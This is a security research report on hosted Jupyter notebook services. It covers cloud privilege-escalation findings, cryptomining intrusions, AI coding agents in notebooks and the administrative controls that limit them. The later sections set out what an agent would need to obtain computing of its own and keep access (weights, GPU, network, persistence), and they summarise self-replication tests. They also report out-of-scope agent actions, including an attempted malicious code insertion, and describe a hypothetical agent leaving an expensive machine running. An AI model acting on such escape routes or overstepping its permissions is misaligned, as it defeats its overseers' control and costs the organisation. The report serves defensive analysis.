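In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) describe two weaknesses they found for the security company XM Cyber. One was in Ray on Vertex AI, a service that spreads AI work across a group of machines. If a project already had such a group, someone with just the read-only Vertex AI Viewer role could get full control of the group's main machine.

That person could then use the service agent's credentials to read and change files in storage buckets and data in BigQuery. The service agent's role also included permission to obtain credentials for other accounts, but when Shparaga and Hasson tried this, the token's access scopes blocked it.

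The other weakness was in Agent Engine, which runs customers' AI agents (systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps). The attacker needed permission to update an existing agent. They could then add code to one of its tools that obtained the service agent's credentials the next time anyone used that tool. Those credentials gave access to users' conversations, the agents' stored memories and files in the project's buckets.

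Google told Shparaga and Hasson that both services were "working as intended", but forwarded their report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. Google had not changed either default when the researchers published in January. It is unclear whether it has narrowed either since.

#### Unit 42 and Google's private software

In March, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, published *Double Agents*, which describes a demonstration that used the same Agent Engine identity. The team built an agent that would reveal its machine's credentials and deployed it in a test environment. With those credentials, the team could read the files in every storage bucket in the customer's project.

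The team could also download software images from private Google repositories that ordinary customer accounts couldn't open. These images contain the software that runs Agent Engine, so an attacker could study them for further flaws.

Unit 42 found the name of a restricted Google bucket but couldn't open it. The service agent's credentials had access scopes for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, but the agent lacked the separate permissions needed to use them. Google confirmed that the agent couldn't alter the images used in production. Altering them would have put other customers at risk.

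A real attacker would first have to get a malicious agent into the customer's project, either by having permission to deploy one or by tricking a developer into deploying it. Unit 42 thinks the second is plausible because developers share ready-made agents, but its test didn't measure how often developers would be tricked.

Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It also recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own service account, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Google has since changed the deployment process, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work, but the default permissions may not be narrower.

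The two Agent Engine demonstrations used the same service agent, and both list the same four permissions for reading storage. They therefore confirm the same broad default and are not fully independent.

#### How this applies to notebooks

XM Cyber and Unit 42 each had to find a way to run code on the machine. A notebook user can already do that, since notebooks are made to run code. If the notebook's service account has broad permissions, the user has them without exploiting any flaw.

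Only people with permission to act as the service account can use Workbench's service-account mode, so an administrator has at least had a chance to consider what the account can do. An administrator who gave someone the Viewer role in a project with a Ray cluster had no such warning.

### Flaws in Jupyter itself

Hosted notebooks also inherit flaws from Jupyter. Jiang, Pressato and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem*, searched for security fixes in 156 code repositories belonging to three Jupyter projects. One of the projects, JupyterHub, provides notebooks to many users at once.

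The repositories contained 40,962 code changes. The researchers searched the programmers' notes on each change for security terms and kept the 400 changes whose notes contained them. A language model then matched the notes for 323 of these to a list of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness. Most of these came from automatic scans and were irrelevant. After removing them and checking the rest by hand, the researchers had 62 security-related changes.

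Of the 62 fixes, 14 dealt with cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request to another site. Another 17 dealt with access control, for example by adding a login check to a page that had none. Both problems are common on the web, but they can be more serious on a notebook server because it can run any code its user could run.

The researchers also collected 60 published vulnerability reports from 2015 to 2024. Most of those rated high or critical again involved web security or access control. The number of reports mentioning Jupyter notebooks doubled between 2023 and 2024, but this doesn't prove the software became less secure, because more people may have been using it or looking for flaws.

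Jiang and colleagues found no security problems in the notebook documents themselves. But a document can exploit a flaw in the program that opens it. They cite a 2024 vulnerability in JupyterLab that let a malicious notebook run a script in the browser of anyone who opened it.

Some of the changes deliberately loosened security to make Jupyter easier to set up. One turned off warnings about missing encryption on single-user servers. That is reasonable on a personal computer, but Jiang and colleagues warn that the same settings are risky on a server open to a public network.

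The count of 62 changes is probably low, since a keyword search misses any fix whose note doesn't mention security. It also doesn't show how many servers ran the faulty versions or whether anyone attacked them. AWS and Google put their own login in front of Jupyter, which should keep outsiders away from many of these flaws, but it gives less protection to a user who logs in and then opens a malicious notebook.

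### Who is responsible for a broad default identity

Google treated Tenable's finding as a bug and XM Cyber's as normal behaviour. This is most likely because Tenable's attacker could reach a stranger in another organisation, while XM Cyber's attacker already had some permissions in the customer's project and gained more there.

Cloud providers generally follow a shared responsibility model, in which the provider protects the underlying systems and the customer decides who can use its resources. On this view, anyone allowed to update an agent can run code as that agent, so a customer should give that permission only to people it trusts with the agent's data. Google also can't know in advance which files a customer's agents will need, and customers can replace the default identity with one that has fewer permissions.

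The researchers think this asks too much of customers. Ofir Shaty of Unit 42, quoted by The Hacker News, calls broad default permissions "a dangerous security flaw by design". Shparaga and Hasson describe service agents as "invisible" because Google creates them and often gives them broad permissions automatically. Customers can't sensibly limit an identity they don't know about. ThaiCERT's *Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Discovered in Google Vertex AI* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, describes XM Cyber's findings as a high-severity vulnerability and attributes it to insecure defaults.

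Both sides have a commercial interest in their answer. XM Cyber and Palo Alto Networks sell products that detect this kind of problem. Google would have to narrow a default, which would take work and could break existing customers' software.

The researchers' case is more convincing for Ray than for Agent Engine. An administrator who gives someone a "Viewer" role has no reason to expect that person can change files. It is much less surprising that someone who can rewrite an agent's code can also use the agent's access. Even so, few agents are likely to need access to every storage bucket in a project, so Google could reasonably give them less by default, as it has done since 2024 with the default Compute Engine account in new organisations.

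## Recorded intrusions that used notebooks

Attackers have used notebook services to get computing power at someone else's expense, but few public reports describe this. The two most detailed accounts come from Sysdig, a cloud security software company. The first, from 2023, describes attack software that started SageMaker notebook instances. The second, from 2026, describes an intruder who launched an ordinary virtual machine and had a script for running Jupyter on such a machine.

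### AMBERSQUID

Cryptocurrency mining means running calculations that a currency's network rewards with coins. Renting a cloud machine for this usually costs more than the coins are worth, so mining on one is profitable mainly when somebody else pays the rental bill.

*AWS's Hidden Threat* (Brucato, 2023) describes a cryptocurrency mining operation that Sysdig named AMBERSQUID. The company found it while examining 1.7 million container images on Docker Hub, a public image library. Scanning the files did not flag the software, and the researchers discovered what it did only by running it. The earliest account they linked to the operation dated from May 2022.

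The attackers had stolen credentials for a victim's AWS account, and the container's scripts used them to create new roles, including one with full access to SageMaker. The scripts then started miners in several AWS services across many regions. In SageMaker, they created notebook instances with a start-up script that ran the miner.

Administrators normally use these start-up scripts to install packages. AWS runs the script every time the instance starts, so the attackers never had to open Jupyter or run a cell, and restarting the notebook would also have restarted the miner.

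#### Staying within the quotas

According to Brucato, the attackers avoided the approval that AWS would have required if they had launched many machines on EC2 alone. This is plausible because each service has its own quota, so an attacker who uses a little of each may never need to ask for an increase.

The attackers still had to stay within those quotas. One script checked the account's container quota and started either 30 or six containers per region, depending on the quota. Another launched 16 ordinary EC2 machines in each region. Using many services also made the clean-up harder, since the victim had to find and stop the miners in every one.

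#### What it would have cost a victim

Sysdig used the scripts and AWS's prices to estimate the daily cost to a victim. The last column below extends each estimate to 16 regions, the most Sysdig assumed for any service.

| Service | Regions assumed | Cost per day | Cost per day in 16 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplify (web applications) | 8 | $576 | $1,152 |
| CodeBuild (software testing) | 8 | $403 | $806 |
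| CloudFormation (automated set-up) | 8 | $307 | $614 |
| SageMaker notebook instances | 4 | $306 | $1,224 |
| EC2 virtual machines | 4 | $307 | $1,228 |
| ECS (containers) | 16 | $345 | $345 |
| Total | | $2,244 | $5,369 |

Brucato also says the operation could cost victims over $10,000 a day, more than four times his own total. He explains that the scripts were not running at full power and that attackers could use more regions. Even in 16 regions, the total is about $5,400, so reaching $10,000 would take more regions, more machines or larger ones.

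The SageMaker figure is probably too high as well. It is based on eight machines in each of four regions, at about 40 cents an hour each. The script requested a smaller type that costs about an eighth as much, so 32 of them would cost around $38 a day. Neither type has a GPU, so AMBERSQUID used notebook instances as cheap processors, and its scripts did not use SageMaker's more powerful machines.

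The attackers' cryptocurrency wallets had received about $18,300 in four currencies, at the values Sysdig gives. It isn't clear how much of this came from AWS accounts, let alone from notebooks, because the group's earlier containers mined on whatever computer ran them. Sysdig found the attackers' tools rather than a victim, so its report is good evidence that someone automated mining on notebook instances but gives little information about how often this worked.

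#### AWS's response

When AWS suspects that someone has stolen an access key, it can attach a policy that blocks the actions thieves commonly use. In October 2024 it added about 29 actions to that policy. *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* (Clark, 2024) links several of these actions to AMBERSQUID, but this is Sysdig's inference, not an explanation from AWS.

AWS had extended the policy again by March 2026. It now blocks some SageMaker actions and stops the stolen key from assigning a role to a new resource. A new notebook instance needs a role, so the thief shouldn't be able to create an instance with that key. But the policy takes effect only after AWS notices the theft, and a miner can start within minutes.

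### Mining on free Vertex AI notebooks

*Google's Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked* (Clark, 2023), published a month before the AMBERSQUID report, describes people mining cryptocurrency on Google's hosted notebooks. They used fake accounts to sign up for free Coursera courses that included Google Cloud access. They used each account to create dozens of notebook machines, which mined until the free allowance ran out.

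The scheme clearly misused hosted notebooks, but nobody broke into a customer's account. The provider paid for the computing. Clark estimates that each machine earned only a dollar or two in its lifetime, so the scheme depended on creating accounts automatically.

Clark says the attackers wanted GPUs, but the commands he reproduces request machines with six CPUs and no GPU. The software image on those machines can use a GPU if there is one, which may explain the confusion.

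### The intrusion of 28 November 2025

The more recent case began with working AWS credentials that a company had left in public storage buckets. The attacker was searching for bucket names typical of AI tools and found these buckets, which held documents for an AI system. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) reconstructs the next two hours from the account's log of control-plane requests.

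With the stolen credentials, the attacker could view most of the account but couldn't administer it. The attacker could also change the code of the company's Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. One of these functions had an administrator's role. The attacker replaced its code with a program that created new access keys for an administrator, then read the keys in the program's output. This was done eight minutes after the credentials were stolen, by a method similar to XM Cyber's Agent Engine demonstration.

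Three minutes later, the attacker created a new administrator called "backdoor-admin". About an hour into the attack, they started using language models through Amazon Bedrock at the victim's expense, after checking that the account wasn't recording prompts. They made 13 requests to nine models.

#### Five minutes on a GPU machine

After an hour and 42 minutes, the attacker tried five times to launch an EC2 machine with eight H100 GPUs. All five attempts failed with a capacity error because AWS had no such machine available, not because of a permission or a quota.

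The attacker then launched a machine with eight A100s, enough to run a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. They shut it down after five minutes, and Brucato and Clark could not establish why. AWS's *Impact*, a guide to what attackers do once inside an account, says that intruders sometimes delete machines to remove evidence, but this attacker may equally have been testing whether the launch would work.

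At the $32.77 an hour that Brucato and Clark give, five minutes cost about $2.73, and a full month would have cost around $23,600. That hourly price matches an estimate in one of the attacker's scripts, and the victim's actual price may have differed. The attacker lost access to the account nine minutes after the launches began, according to the timeline.

#### The JupyterLab script

The attacker had also saved a script in the victim's storage for setting up a GPU machine. The script would have installed machine-learning libraries, started a JupyterLab server open to the internet, and begun training a model.

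The training would have failed because the script tried to download its code from an Anthropic repository that doesn't exist. But JupyterLab would probably still have started, and the attacker could then have returned to the machine through a web browser even after the company cancelled the stolen keys. Brucato and Clark do not report that the script ever ran, and they are unsure whether the attacker wanted to train a model or resell the computing power.

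The invented repository is one of several good reasons to think that a language model wrote some of the code. The attacker also tried to enter AWS accounts with numbers such as 123456789012, and named one session "claude-session". These details are weaker evidence for Sysdig's suggestion that models also made decisions during the attack, since a person could have pasted in the code and chosen each step.

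### Why it matters that this was an ordinary virtual machine

Although a virtual machine running JupyterLab looks much like a hosted notebook to its user, it is quite different for the company that has to prevent or investigate an attack.

The victim could have blocked the GPU machine with a rule against launching large EC2 machines, but would have needed a separate rule to block a SageMaker notebook. AWS's *Governance and control* therefore gives example policies for SageMaker, including one that stops users from creating notebook instances with root access.

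The company could also have found the machine in its list of EC2 machines and seen the machine's internet traffic in the flow logs. It could have done neither with a SageMaker Studio notebook on default settings.

Cancelling the stolen keys would also have had different effects. The attacker had created a firewall rule that allowed connections from any address, so anyone could have reached JupyterLab directly, even without the keys. SageMaker requires users to sign in through AWS, so an attacker without valid credentials couldn't have signed in again, but code already running in the notebook would have continued.

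The attacker listed SageMaker's models and training jobs during the intrusion, but Brucato and Clark report no attempt to create a notebook there, so this should not be counted as an attack on a hosted notebook. AMBERSQUID qualifies as one, although its operators used the notebook instances only to run a start-up script.

### The search for newer cases

Searches for SageMaker and Workbench incidents from 2025 and 2026 found no public report of an attacker taking over or misusing a managed GPU notebook. The searches were limited and did not cover Colab Enterprise or Microsoft's Azure.

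The reported cases from the same period involved machines other than notebooks. In November 2025, Amazon detected a campaign in which attackers used stolen credentials to mine cryptocurrency on EC2 and on ECS, its container service. TechRadar's *AWS systems targeted by crypto mining scam using hijacked IAM credentials* reports that the attackers checked the victims' quotas, then tried to launch various machines, including powerful GPU ones. Most of the miners were running within minutes.

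In July 2026, the security company Darktrace described a hijacked EC2 machine that passed requests to language models on Bedrock. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) reports that the intruder used the machine to mine cryptocurrency, although the machine's identity also gave access to the models.

AWS's incident-response team publishes a catalogue of techniques it has seen attackers use against customers. In June 2026, the catalogue listed the hijacking of computing power in four services (EC2, two container services and a virtual-desktop service) but not in SageMaker.

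The absence of notebook hijacking from AWS's catalogue is some evidence that it is less common than EC2 hijacking, but not that it never happens. AWS says the catalogue is incomplete and focuses on the techniques AWS has the most data on. The catalogue also leaves out anything known only from outside security researchers, which may be why it doesn't include AMBERSQUID's use of notebook instances.

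### Why misuse of notebooks may stay hidden

An intruder in a notebook can look much like a researcher, especially when the intruder uses a stolen identity. Both may install unfamiliar packages, download large files and leave a session open for days.

Security software may not draw attention to the first sign of an intrusion either. Palo Alto Networks' *Unusual AWS SageMaker notebook access* describes an alert for an identity that opens a SageMaker notebook for the first time. The company rates its severity as only "Informational", understandably, since every new researcher would set it off. A busy security team is unlikely to investigate it.

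If the provider notices the misuse first, it usually tells only the customer. Google Cloud sends an alert when it detects cryptocurrency mining in a project, and asks the customer to review the logs and stop the activity. It may also suspend the affected resources, and the customer can appeal the suspension.

Even the customer whose project was hijacked may not learn that a notebook was involved. In *Project Suspended for “Hijacked Resources”*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer complained that the suspension notice did not identify the stolen credentials or the affected resources. This is one person's complaint, and Google may have given more detail later.

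A company that works out what happened still has little reason to publish it. A report would be embarrassing and might help other attackers. Breach-reporting laws mostly cover personal data or essential services, so a company that has lost only some GPU time can often deal with the bill privately.

### The limits of vendor case reports

Sysdig can describe only attacks it sees, either among its customers or in public places such as Docker Hub, and it chooses which of these to publish. An unusual attack makes a better report than another routine mining case, so two published cases can't show how common notebook attacks are or which methods attackers prefer.

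The company also has a commercial interest in making attacks look serious. Two examples are Brucato's headline cost of $10,000 a day and the claim that the November attacker used 19 different identities. The attacker used 11 identities, five user accounts and six roles. Brucato and Clark get 19 by adding the five accounts to the 14 sessions in which the attacker used a role.

The November report is also inconsistent about whether the attacker managed to use the roles "sysadmin" and "netadmin". According to the main text, the attacker failed, but according to the timeline, the attacker succeeded within six minutes. If the timeline is right, the attacker had more access at that point than the main text suggests.

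Other publications repeat the case without adding evidence. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Attack Breaches AWS Cloud in Under 10 Minutes* (2026) is an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing AI Workloads in AWS* quotes the eight-minute figure and credits Sysdig.

Retellings can also introduce mistakes. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* says the "stevan-gpu-monster" machine would have cost $23,600 a month if nobody had stopped the attackers. In Sysdig's account, that machine never started, and the price was for the smaller one, which the attacker shut down without any intervention.

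Hackread obtained a statement from AWS, which said that its services "operated as designed" and that Sysdig's report describes an account compromised through misconfigured storage buckets. AWS did not dispute the report, but its statement doesn't independently confirm the timeline, the GPU launch or the JupyterLab script.

Sysdig publishes much more technical detail than a typical news report, including the AMBERSQUID wallets and Docker Hub accounts and the internet addresses from the November attack. Other researchers can search their own logs for those addresses. Only the victim or AWS could check what happened inside the account, and Sysdig does not name the victim.

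## AI agents working in notebooks

The intruders in Sysdig's reports were people, even if a language model wrote some of their code. AWS and Google now offer AI agents that work in notebooks with permission. The user describes a task, and the agent writes code, runs it, reads the result and decides what to do next. The agent's language model usually runs on a company's servers, while the notebook runs the code that the model writes.

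An administrator deciding whether to allow this needs to know whose permissions the agent's code has and which steps a person must approve.

### Assistants built into the notebook

Colab Enterprise includes Google's Data Science Agent, which can clean data, draw charts and train models. Anyone with the Colab Enterprise User role can use it, according to Google Cloud's *Use the Data Science Agent*. The first time someone uses the agent, a dialog connects their Google account to it. The agent's code runs only in the notebook's runtime, but a runtime has end-user credentials by default, so the code can send requests to other Google Cloud services as the user.

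When the agent suggests code, the user can add it to the notebook, add it and run it, or discard it. The agent can also propose a multi-step plan. According to Google Cloud's *Use the Colab Enterprise Data Science Agent with BigQuery*, the user starts the plan with one click and the code appears as the plan runs. The user therefore approves a description of the work before seeing all the code.

In SageMaker Studio, JupyterLab comes with AWS's coding assistant, Kiro. Users can add others, including Claude, Gemini and Codex, according to AWS's *Using a coding assistant to expedite your machine learning workflows*. Users sign in to Kiro separately, and a free account linked to Google or GitHub is enough. That account gives access to the language model but doesn't set the assistant's cloud permissions. Commands the assistant runs on the notebook's machine can use the execution role, like any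 other program there.

Under AWS's instructions for running Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, an administrator gives the execution role permission to use Bedrock's models. The instructions don't list which commands a user has to approve, so the approval rules probably depend on the assistant and its settings.

AWS has another assistant, the SageMaker Data Agent, in a separate workspace called SageMaker Unified Studio. For complex work, it proposes a plan and asks for approval before each step, according to AWS's *Using the SageMaker Data Agent for data analytics tasks*. AWS says an administrator can turn the agent off by denying certain requests in the policy for the project's role, which suggests that the agent makes those requests with that role instead of the user's personal identity.

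According to Google Cloud's troubleshooting advice, Workbench has a button in JupyterLab that opens Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. Commands run from there could use the notebook's service account or its owner's credentials, depending on how the creator set up the notebook.

Requiring approval protects the notebook only if people read what they approve. In Wu and colleagues' log, students typically ran an assistant's code about 11 seconds after pasting it. With a button that accepts and runs code, users don't need to paste it at all.

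### Agents that connect from outside

An agent on a researcher's laptop can also use a notebook through a connector. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving agents access to tools.

Google released an MCP server for Colab in March 2026. The user opens a notebook in a browser and gives the agent a task. The agent can then create cells, install packages and run code while the user watches. Mew (2026), in *Announcing the Colab MCP Server*, presents this partly as a precaution, since it keeps an autonomous agent's code off the user's computer. The code can still affect whatever the notebook can reach.

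In June, Google added a command-line tool that works without an open notebook. Google says any agent that can use a terminal can use it. In Google's example, a user asks an agent in a single prompt to fine-tune Gemma 3 1B, an open-weight model with a billion parameters. The agent requests a T4 GPU, installs the libraries, runs the user's script, downloads the result and releases the machine.

According to Google's *Colab CLI* documentation, the tool can request GPUs as large as an H100 and runs a background program that stops Colab from closing an idle machine, even with no browser tab open. By default, it signs in with Google credentials already on the user's computer. The documentation doesn't mention Colab Enterprise, so it isn't evidence that an agent can start a company's runtimes in the same way.

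Since March 2026, SageMaker Studio has accepted connections from Kiro and Cursor, two code editors with built-in agents, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Studio launches support for Kiro and Cursor IDEs* (2026). Connecting can start a workspace that was off. The permission to connect belongs to the AWS identity on the user's own computer, not to the workspace's execution role, according to AWS's *Set up remote access*. Once the editor has connected, code on the workspace presumably uses the execution role, so an administrator has to check the permissions of both.

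Other connectors give an agent access to the control plane. With the AWS MCP Server, an agent can do what its user can do in AWS, and connecting adds no permissions, according to AWS. The user normally signs in and approves the connection once, and the agent can then renew its access without asking again. Software that already has AWS credentials can connect without browser approval.

Google Cloud has a similar connector for its Agent Platform. Google Cloud says the connector turns on automatically when a customer enables the platform's API. The Data Science Agent needs the same API, so customers who enable it to use the agent also get the connector. Administrators can restrict the connector with deny policies.

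| Way of working | Identity the agent uses | What a person approves |
|---|---|---|
| Data Science Agent in Colab Enterprise | The user's, by default | A piece of code or a whole plan |
| Assistant in SageMaker Studio | The execution role | The sign-in; later steps depend on the assistant |
| SageMaker Data Agent | Apparently the project's role | Each step of a plan |
| Colab's MCP connector | The user's Colab session | Connecting the agent and giving it a task |
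| Colab's command-line tool | The user's Google account | The sign-in and the task; further checks depend on the agent |
| Kiro or Cursor connected to Studio | The user's AWS identity to connect, then presumably the execution role | The connection; later steps depend on the editor |
| AWS MCP Server | The user's AWS identity, or one whose credentials the software already has | One authorisation, or none in a browser |

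These products let an agent use permissions that a person or role already has, which protects customers only if those permissions are narrow. In a security post about MCP, AWS warns that developers often let agents use their own administrator credentials. A person with permission to delete every file usually knows which ones matter, but an agent might mistake production data for temporary files or follow hostile instructions hidden in a document it reads, and it can make thousands of requests in seconds. AWS therefore advises customers to assume that an agent might use any permission it has.

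### What an agent would need for computing of its own

An agent would have its own computing resources if it could use a machine for a purpose that nobody responsible for the machine had approved. It would need a GPU, model weights it can read, a network route, permission to start or keep a session, and continued access. A notebook may provide only some of these.

#### A session and a GPU

An agent working in a notebook already has a session, which can often run for many hours, so it may not need another. Whether it can start a new one depends on the identity its code uses. A Studio execution role usually allows the agent to do so.

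An agent is less certain to have a GPU, because the notebook may not include one. The agent can request one itself, as in Google's Gemma example, but the request must stay within the account's limits. If a researcher has already reserved a GPU, it may have plenty of spare capacity, as at Adobe.

#### Weights

Most of the assistants described above use closed models, whose weights stay on the developer's servers. These assistants can't copy themselves to a notebook's GPU, however large the GPU is. They can keep working from the notebook only while the developer's service answers their requests, and the developer can cut off their access.

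The agent could download an open-weight model instead, as a researcher would, and many of these fit on one machine. But that would be a different model and probably a less capable one. Using data up to the third quarter of 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones.

There are two exceptions. An agent that runs on an open-weight model can download its own weights. At a company that develops closed models, a researcher's notebook might have permission to read unreleased weights, and an agent using the same identity could then read them too. AI companies don't disclose how often they set up notebooks this way.

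#### A network route

An agent can use a notebook's default internet access to download weights and exchange data with outside computers. Without a connection, it could still run a saved model but couldn't easily use the output.

Agents have sometimes used open internet connections for things outside their task. In August 2026, AISI reported on 122 runs of seven models in cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It found 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of the runs (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). The models involved included Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

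AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that block cyber misuse. About 8% of runs included an out-of-scope action, but that rate can't be applied to an agent drawing charts in a notebook with its normal safeguards on. The tests are relevant to notebooks because the agents could reach the internet, and some of their actions targeted other people's systems.

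#### Continued access

An agent would also have to keep its access after someone restarts the machine, changes its permissions or notices the bill. Files saved on the disk do nothing until a program runs them, and the customer can delete the machine at any time. Cancelling an agent's access may not take effect immediately. For example, when a customer cancels a connection to the AWS MCP Server, the agent can't renew its access, but its current token can remain valid for up to an hour unless an administrator blocks it separately.

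Computing can also continue after a notebook closes without anyone trying to hide it. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI launches AI agent experience for model customization* (2026) describes coding agents that customize a model, from the first description of the task through fine-tuning to deployment. The finished model runs on Bedrock or a SageMaker endpoint, a separate service that answers requests, so closing the notebook wouldn't stop it.

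### Tests of self-replication

AISI's tests of self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to another machine and keeps the copy running, measure these abilities most directly. The tests come from *RepliBench*, which divides the process into obtaining resources, copying the weights out of storage, setting up a copy on new computers, and keeping it running for a long time. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, include buying computing from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

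The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 groups. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. AISI normally gives a model ten attempts at each task and averages the results.

AISI ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment closed off from real systems, and used simulated payment companies and cloud providers where it could. The agents attempted each task separately, not as a full sequence. AISI says this design is better at ruling out self-replication than at confirming it. A model that fails some of the necessary tasks probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail in practice, where it would have to complete them in order without anyone noticing.

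Performance also varied widely between stages, which the average doesn't show. In the third quarter of 2025, the best models did well on simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to set up a copy on the new machine and keep access to it.

Suppose an agent has to complete five stages in a row without retrying any of them. With a 60% chance of passing each stage, it would finish about 8% of the time (0.6^5). If its chances were instead 95%, 95%, 80%, 20% and 10%, the average would still be 60%, but it would finish only 1.4% of the time.

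In that example, a notebook would make little difference. If the researcher's account already provided the money and computing power, the agent could skip the two stages it was best at, but its chance of finishing would rise only from 1.4% to 1.6%. The real gain could be larger, because agents can often retry and a session with no time limit might make the last stage easier. The models in the original RepliBench paper also had trouble with identity checks, which an agent in a researcher's notebook wouldn't face because the researcher has already signed in.

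The newest of these scores are over a year old, and scores had been rising quickly, so they may well understate what current models can do. AISI also says its tests may underestimate the best possible performance because it doesn't always build custom tools for each model. In its cyber tests, better tools and instructions raised one model's score by nearly ten percentage points.

None of this measures whether an agent would try to replicate without being told to. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI said models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and that there was not yet evidence of spontaneous attempts. The out-of-scope actions in August 2026 justify checking that conclusion against newer models, but acting outside a cyber test falls far short of setting up a lasting copy.

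### Are notebooks a likely route?

Notebooks may be a minor concern because there are easier ways to get GPUs. InfoQ's *Google Launches Colab CLI for Developers, Automation, and AI Agents* (2026) lists Modal, RunPod and Kaggle as services that offer similar remote computing. An agent with money could rent a machine from one of them, and an agent with stolen cloud credentials could launch an ordinary virtual machine, as the intruder in November 2025 did. No researcher would be using that machine every day, so none would notice it running slowly. Buying computing was also among the tasks that the models AISI tested did best, at least in simulation.

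The opposite view is that an agent in a notebook doesn't need to buy anything, because a person has already passed the identity checks, an organisation pays the bill, and the machine often has internet access and sometimes an idle GPU. If the agent downloads a model and runs it for hours, this looks like ordinary use of the notebook. AWS and Google are making it easier to use agents in notebooks, so more agents will probably have this access as part of their normal work.

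These views are about different agents. The easier routes matter most for an agent that starts outside an organisation, or that already has money and accounts. They matter much less for an agent that a researcher has asked to work in a notebook, because using the machine it is already on takes less effort than opening an account elsewhere. People who run a notebook service can't control what Modal or RunPod sells, so they should worry mainly about agents already working in their notebooks.

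The evidence that such an agent would misuse the notebook is still indirect. It consists of product documentation, tests of separate abilities in a sandbox, and out-of-scope actions during cyber evaluations.

An agent can use computing without approval even if it never replicates itself, and the most likely case is mundane. A researcher asks an agent to make sure a slow training run finishes by Monday. The agent starts a larger machine because the execution role allows it, and leaves the machine on after the run finishes. At the $120 an hour assumed earlier for eight B200s, leaving it on for a weekend would cost about $5,800.

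## Settings and logs that limit a notebook

The agent that left eight B200s running all weekend needed a role that could start the larger machine, enough quota for it, and a session with no idle timer. An administrator could have changed any one of these beforehand. AWS and Google explain in detail how to change them, but their guides give no figures on how much misuse the settings prevent.

### Who may start a session

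An administrator can attach conditions to the permission that lets a Studio user generate a sign-in link. *Permissions management*, a guide that AWS now keeps for historical reference, gives sample policies. One allows links only for requests from the company's own IP addresses. Another requires a label on the person to match a label on the profile, so a researcher can't open a colleague's workspace.

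The first policy stops someone with a researcher's stolen credentials from opening the notebook from outside the company's network. It also blocks a researcher at a conference, unless the company provides a remote connection. The policy doesn't stop code that is already running, or prevent the thief from using the same credentials on other AWS services.

In Colab Enterprise, an administrator can give one person, a group or a whole company domain access to a runtime template, and revoke that access later, according to Google Cloud's *Manage access to a runtime template*. Nobody can edit a template after creating it. To tighten its settings, the administrator has to create a replacement, revoke access to the original and delete any runtimes people made from it. Otherwise those runtimes can keep the old settings for months.

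### Machine types, images and start-up scripts

AWS can check the details of a request before allowing it. The table lists the conditions from AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon SageMaker* that are most relevant to notebooks. In a policy, each condition's name starts with "sagemaker:".

| Request | What it creates | Conditions a policy can check |
|---|---|---|
| CreateApp | A running Studio application | InstanceTypes, ImageArns, StudioLifecycleConfigArns |
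| CreateSpace | A Studio workspace | The same three, and RemoteAccess |
| CreateDomain | A Studio domain | AppNetworkAccessType, VpcSubnets, VpcSecurityGroupIds |
| CreateNotebookInstance | One of the older notebook instances | InstanceTypes, DirectInternetAccess, RootAccess, MinimumInstanceMetadataServiceVersion, NotebookInstanceLifecycleConfigArns |
| CreateTrainingJob | A training job on other machines | InstanceTypes, MaxRuntimeInSeconds, NetworkIsolation, VpcSubnets |

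The InstanceTypes condition limits which types of machine someone can start, but not how many of a permitted type. AWS's sample policy for Studio permits three small types, none with a GPU, so a researcher who needs a GPU has to ask for one.

The two conditions with "LifecycleConfig" in their names cover start-up scripts. AMBERSQUID's operators ran their miner from such a script, and a list of approved scripts could have blocked it. But they also created new roles, so a rule attached only to the researchers' role wouldn't have restricted them. The company would have needed a service control policy, which covers every identity in the accounts it applies to.

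The RemoteAccess setting lets an administrator prevent editors such as Kiro and Cursor from connecting to a workspace. Blocking them removes one route for an outside agent, but it also takes away editors that many programmers prefer to JupyterLab.

#### Errors in AWS's sample policies

Administrators should test AWS's sample policies before relying on them. One is supposed to make every new Studio domain use the customer's VPC, but AWS refuses a request only if the network mode isn't VPC-only and the request names no subnets or security groups. A request for a domain in the default mode normally names a subnet for file-system traffic, so AWS would probably allow it. A rule that checks only the network mode would fix this.

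The sample for software images permits every image except those on its list, so an administrator who lists the approved images will block them and permit all others.

Even if the rule on new domains is correct, the administrator also has to restrict permission to update domains, because someone with that permission can change a domain's network mode later.

### Google's policies for notebooks

Google Cloud's *Tools and inference controls* lists eight organisation policies for Workbench. The full name of each begins with "constraints/ainotebooks."

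| Policy | What it enforces | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| accessMode | Only the permitted choice of single-user or service-account mode | Broad permissions in either mode |
| disableRootAccess | No root access | Running models and using the notebook's cloud permissions |
| disableTerminal | No terminal in JupyterLab | Running the same commands from a cell |
| disableFileDownloads | No file-download option | Uploading files from a cell, if the notebook has internet access |
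| environmentOptions | Only approved software images | Installing other packages afterwards |
| requireAutoUpgradeSchedule | A schedule for automatic upgrades | Running old software between upgrades |
| restrictPublicIp | No access from public IP addresses | Outgoing connections through a NAT gateway |
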